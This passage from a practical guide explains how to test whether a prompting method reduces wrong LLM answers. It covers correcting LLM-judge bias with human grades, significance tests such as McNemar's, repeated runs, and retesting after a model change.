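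If a second model does the grading, a person should grade a random sample too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that even a judge that agrees closely with people can produce false findings, because its remaining errors may favor one version. The simplest correction adds the judge's average error to its result:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

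If the judge marks 12% of all answers as wrong, but on the sample it marks 10% wrong and people mark 16% wrong, the corrected rate is 12% plus the 6-point difference, or 18%. Each version needs its own correction. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades and 50 answers graded by the judge.

### Weighing fewer errors against lost answers

Suppose a test with 200 questions gives these results.

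| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable (150): right / wrong / declined | 126 / 14 / 10 | 116 / 10 / 24 |
| Unanswerable (50): wrong / declined | 26 / 24 | 14 / 36 |
| Error rate | 20% | 12% |

The method prevents 16 wrong answers and loses 10 right ones, so it is worth using if L is above 10/16, or about 0.6. But a quarter of the test questions had no answer. If only 5% of real questions have no answer, then at the same rates the method would prevent about 37 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 63 right ones. L would then have to be above 1.7.

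The declined questions are also worth rerunning without the exit option, as described earlier. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) did this with two-option questions that models had declined by choosing "Unknown". On the rerun, the models answered about 66% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. When asked why they had declined, they cited a problem with the question at least 94.6% of the time, so their explanations are a poor substitute for the rerun.

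### Could the improvement be chance?

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary by chance. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, each from n questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For a fall from 20% to 12% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.001056), or about 5.2 percentage points, so the 8-point fall is about 1.6 standard errors. On 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.6 points and the same fall is 2.2 standard errors. By convention, a difference of about 2 standard errors or more counts as statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

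This formula treats the runs as independent, as if each had used different questions. When both versions answer the same questions, comparing them item by item is usually more sensitive. Hard questions tend to defeat both versions and easy ones neither, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard choice for such comparisons, uses only the questions whose result changed:

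z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions answered wrongly only without the method, and c is the number answered wrongly only with it. In both columns below, wrong answers fall from 20 to 12 out of 100 questions.

| | Few results changed | Many results changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both versions | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong only without the method (b) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong only with the method (c) | 2 | 8 |
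| z, in standard errors | 2.3 | 1.6 |

In the left column, the method fixed ten errors and introduced only two, which is unlikely to be chance. In the right column, it fixed and introduced so many errors that the comparison provides almost no evidence of improvement. For 15 to 100 questions, Arawjo recommends a variant called the mid-p test. If the method made no real difference, the probability of a result at least this uneven would be about 2% for the left column and 11% for the right.

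Answering each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for a coding test with 164 questions and models that get about half of them right. A difference has to be about 11 percentage points to be significant if the runs count as independent, 8 if the comparison is item by item, and 2 to 4 if repeated answers are also averaged.

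Repeats don't replace new questions, though, because 100 questions answered four times are still 100 questions. Similarly, 20 questions about one lease may provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones, because the answers may be right or wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups of related questions made the standard error three times as large in one reading test.

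Running the unchanged prompt twice helps show how much scores vary by chance, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test. If the two runs differ by 6 points, an 8-point improvement from the method isn't convincing. Even a perfect score can't establish an error rate of zero, because a system with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 100 questions.

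When a set-up combines several methods, it helps to test it with pairs of them removed as well as with each one removed alone. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that two parts of a five-part prompt affected each other, so removing one part at a time was a misleading test of what each contributed.

### When to repeat the test

A change of model is the most important reason to test again. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has to replace the models in its products about once a year because providers withdraw them. A newer model isn't always better with an old prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions sometimes failed on items that older ones had handled, and that performance dropped far more with one prompt than with another.

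Average scores and loose grading can both hide such changes. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes an update that lowered a model's instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 under loose grading. If a program reads the output, the strict result is the relevant one. The paper also cites an experiment in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, so the repeat test should include several runs per question.

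*Prompt Migration* (2025) recommends running the old test on the new model, rewriting the prompts that fail, and repeating until everything passes. Any new failures in regular work then go into the question set. The new model should also answer the questions without the method, because it may no longer need a warning that helped the old model, and the warning could now prevent more right answers than errors.

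The test also needs repeating when the prompt, search tool, type of document or users' questions change. Between tests, someone can grade a few recent answers each week and add any question that produced a fabrication to the question set.
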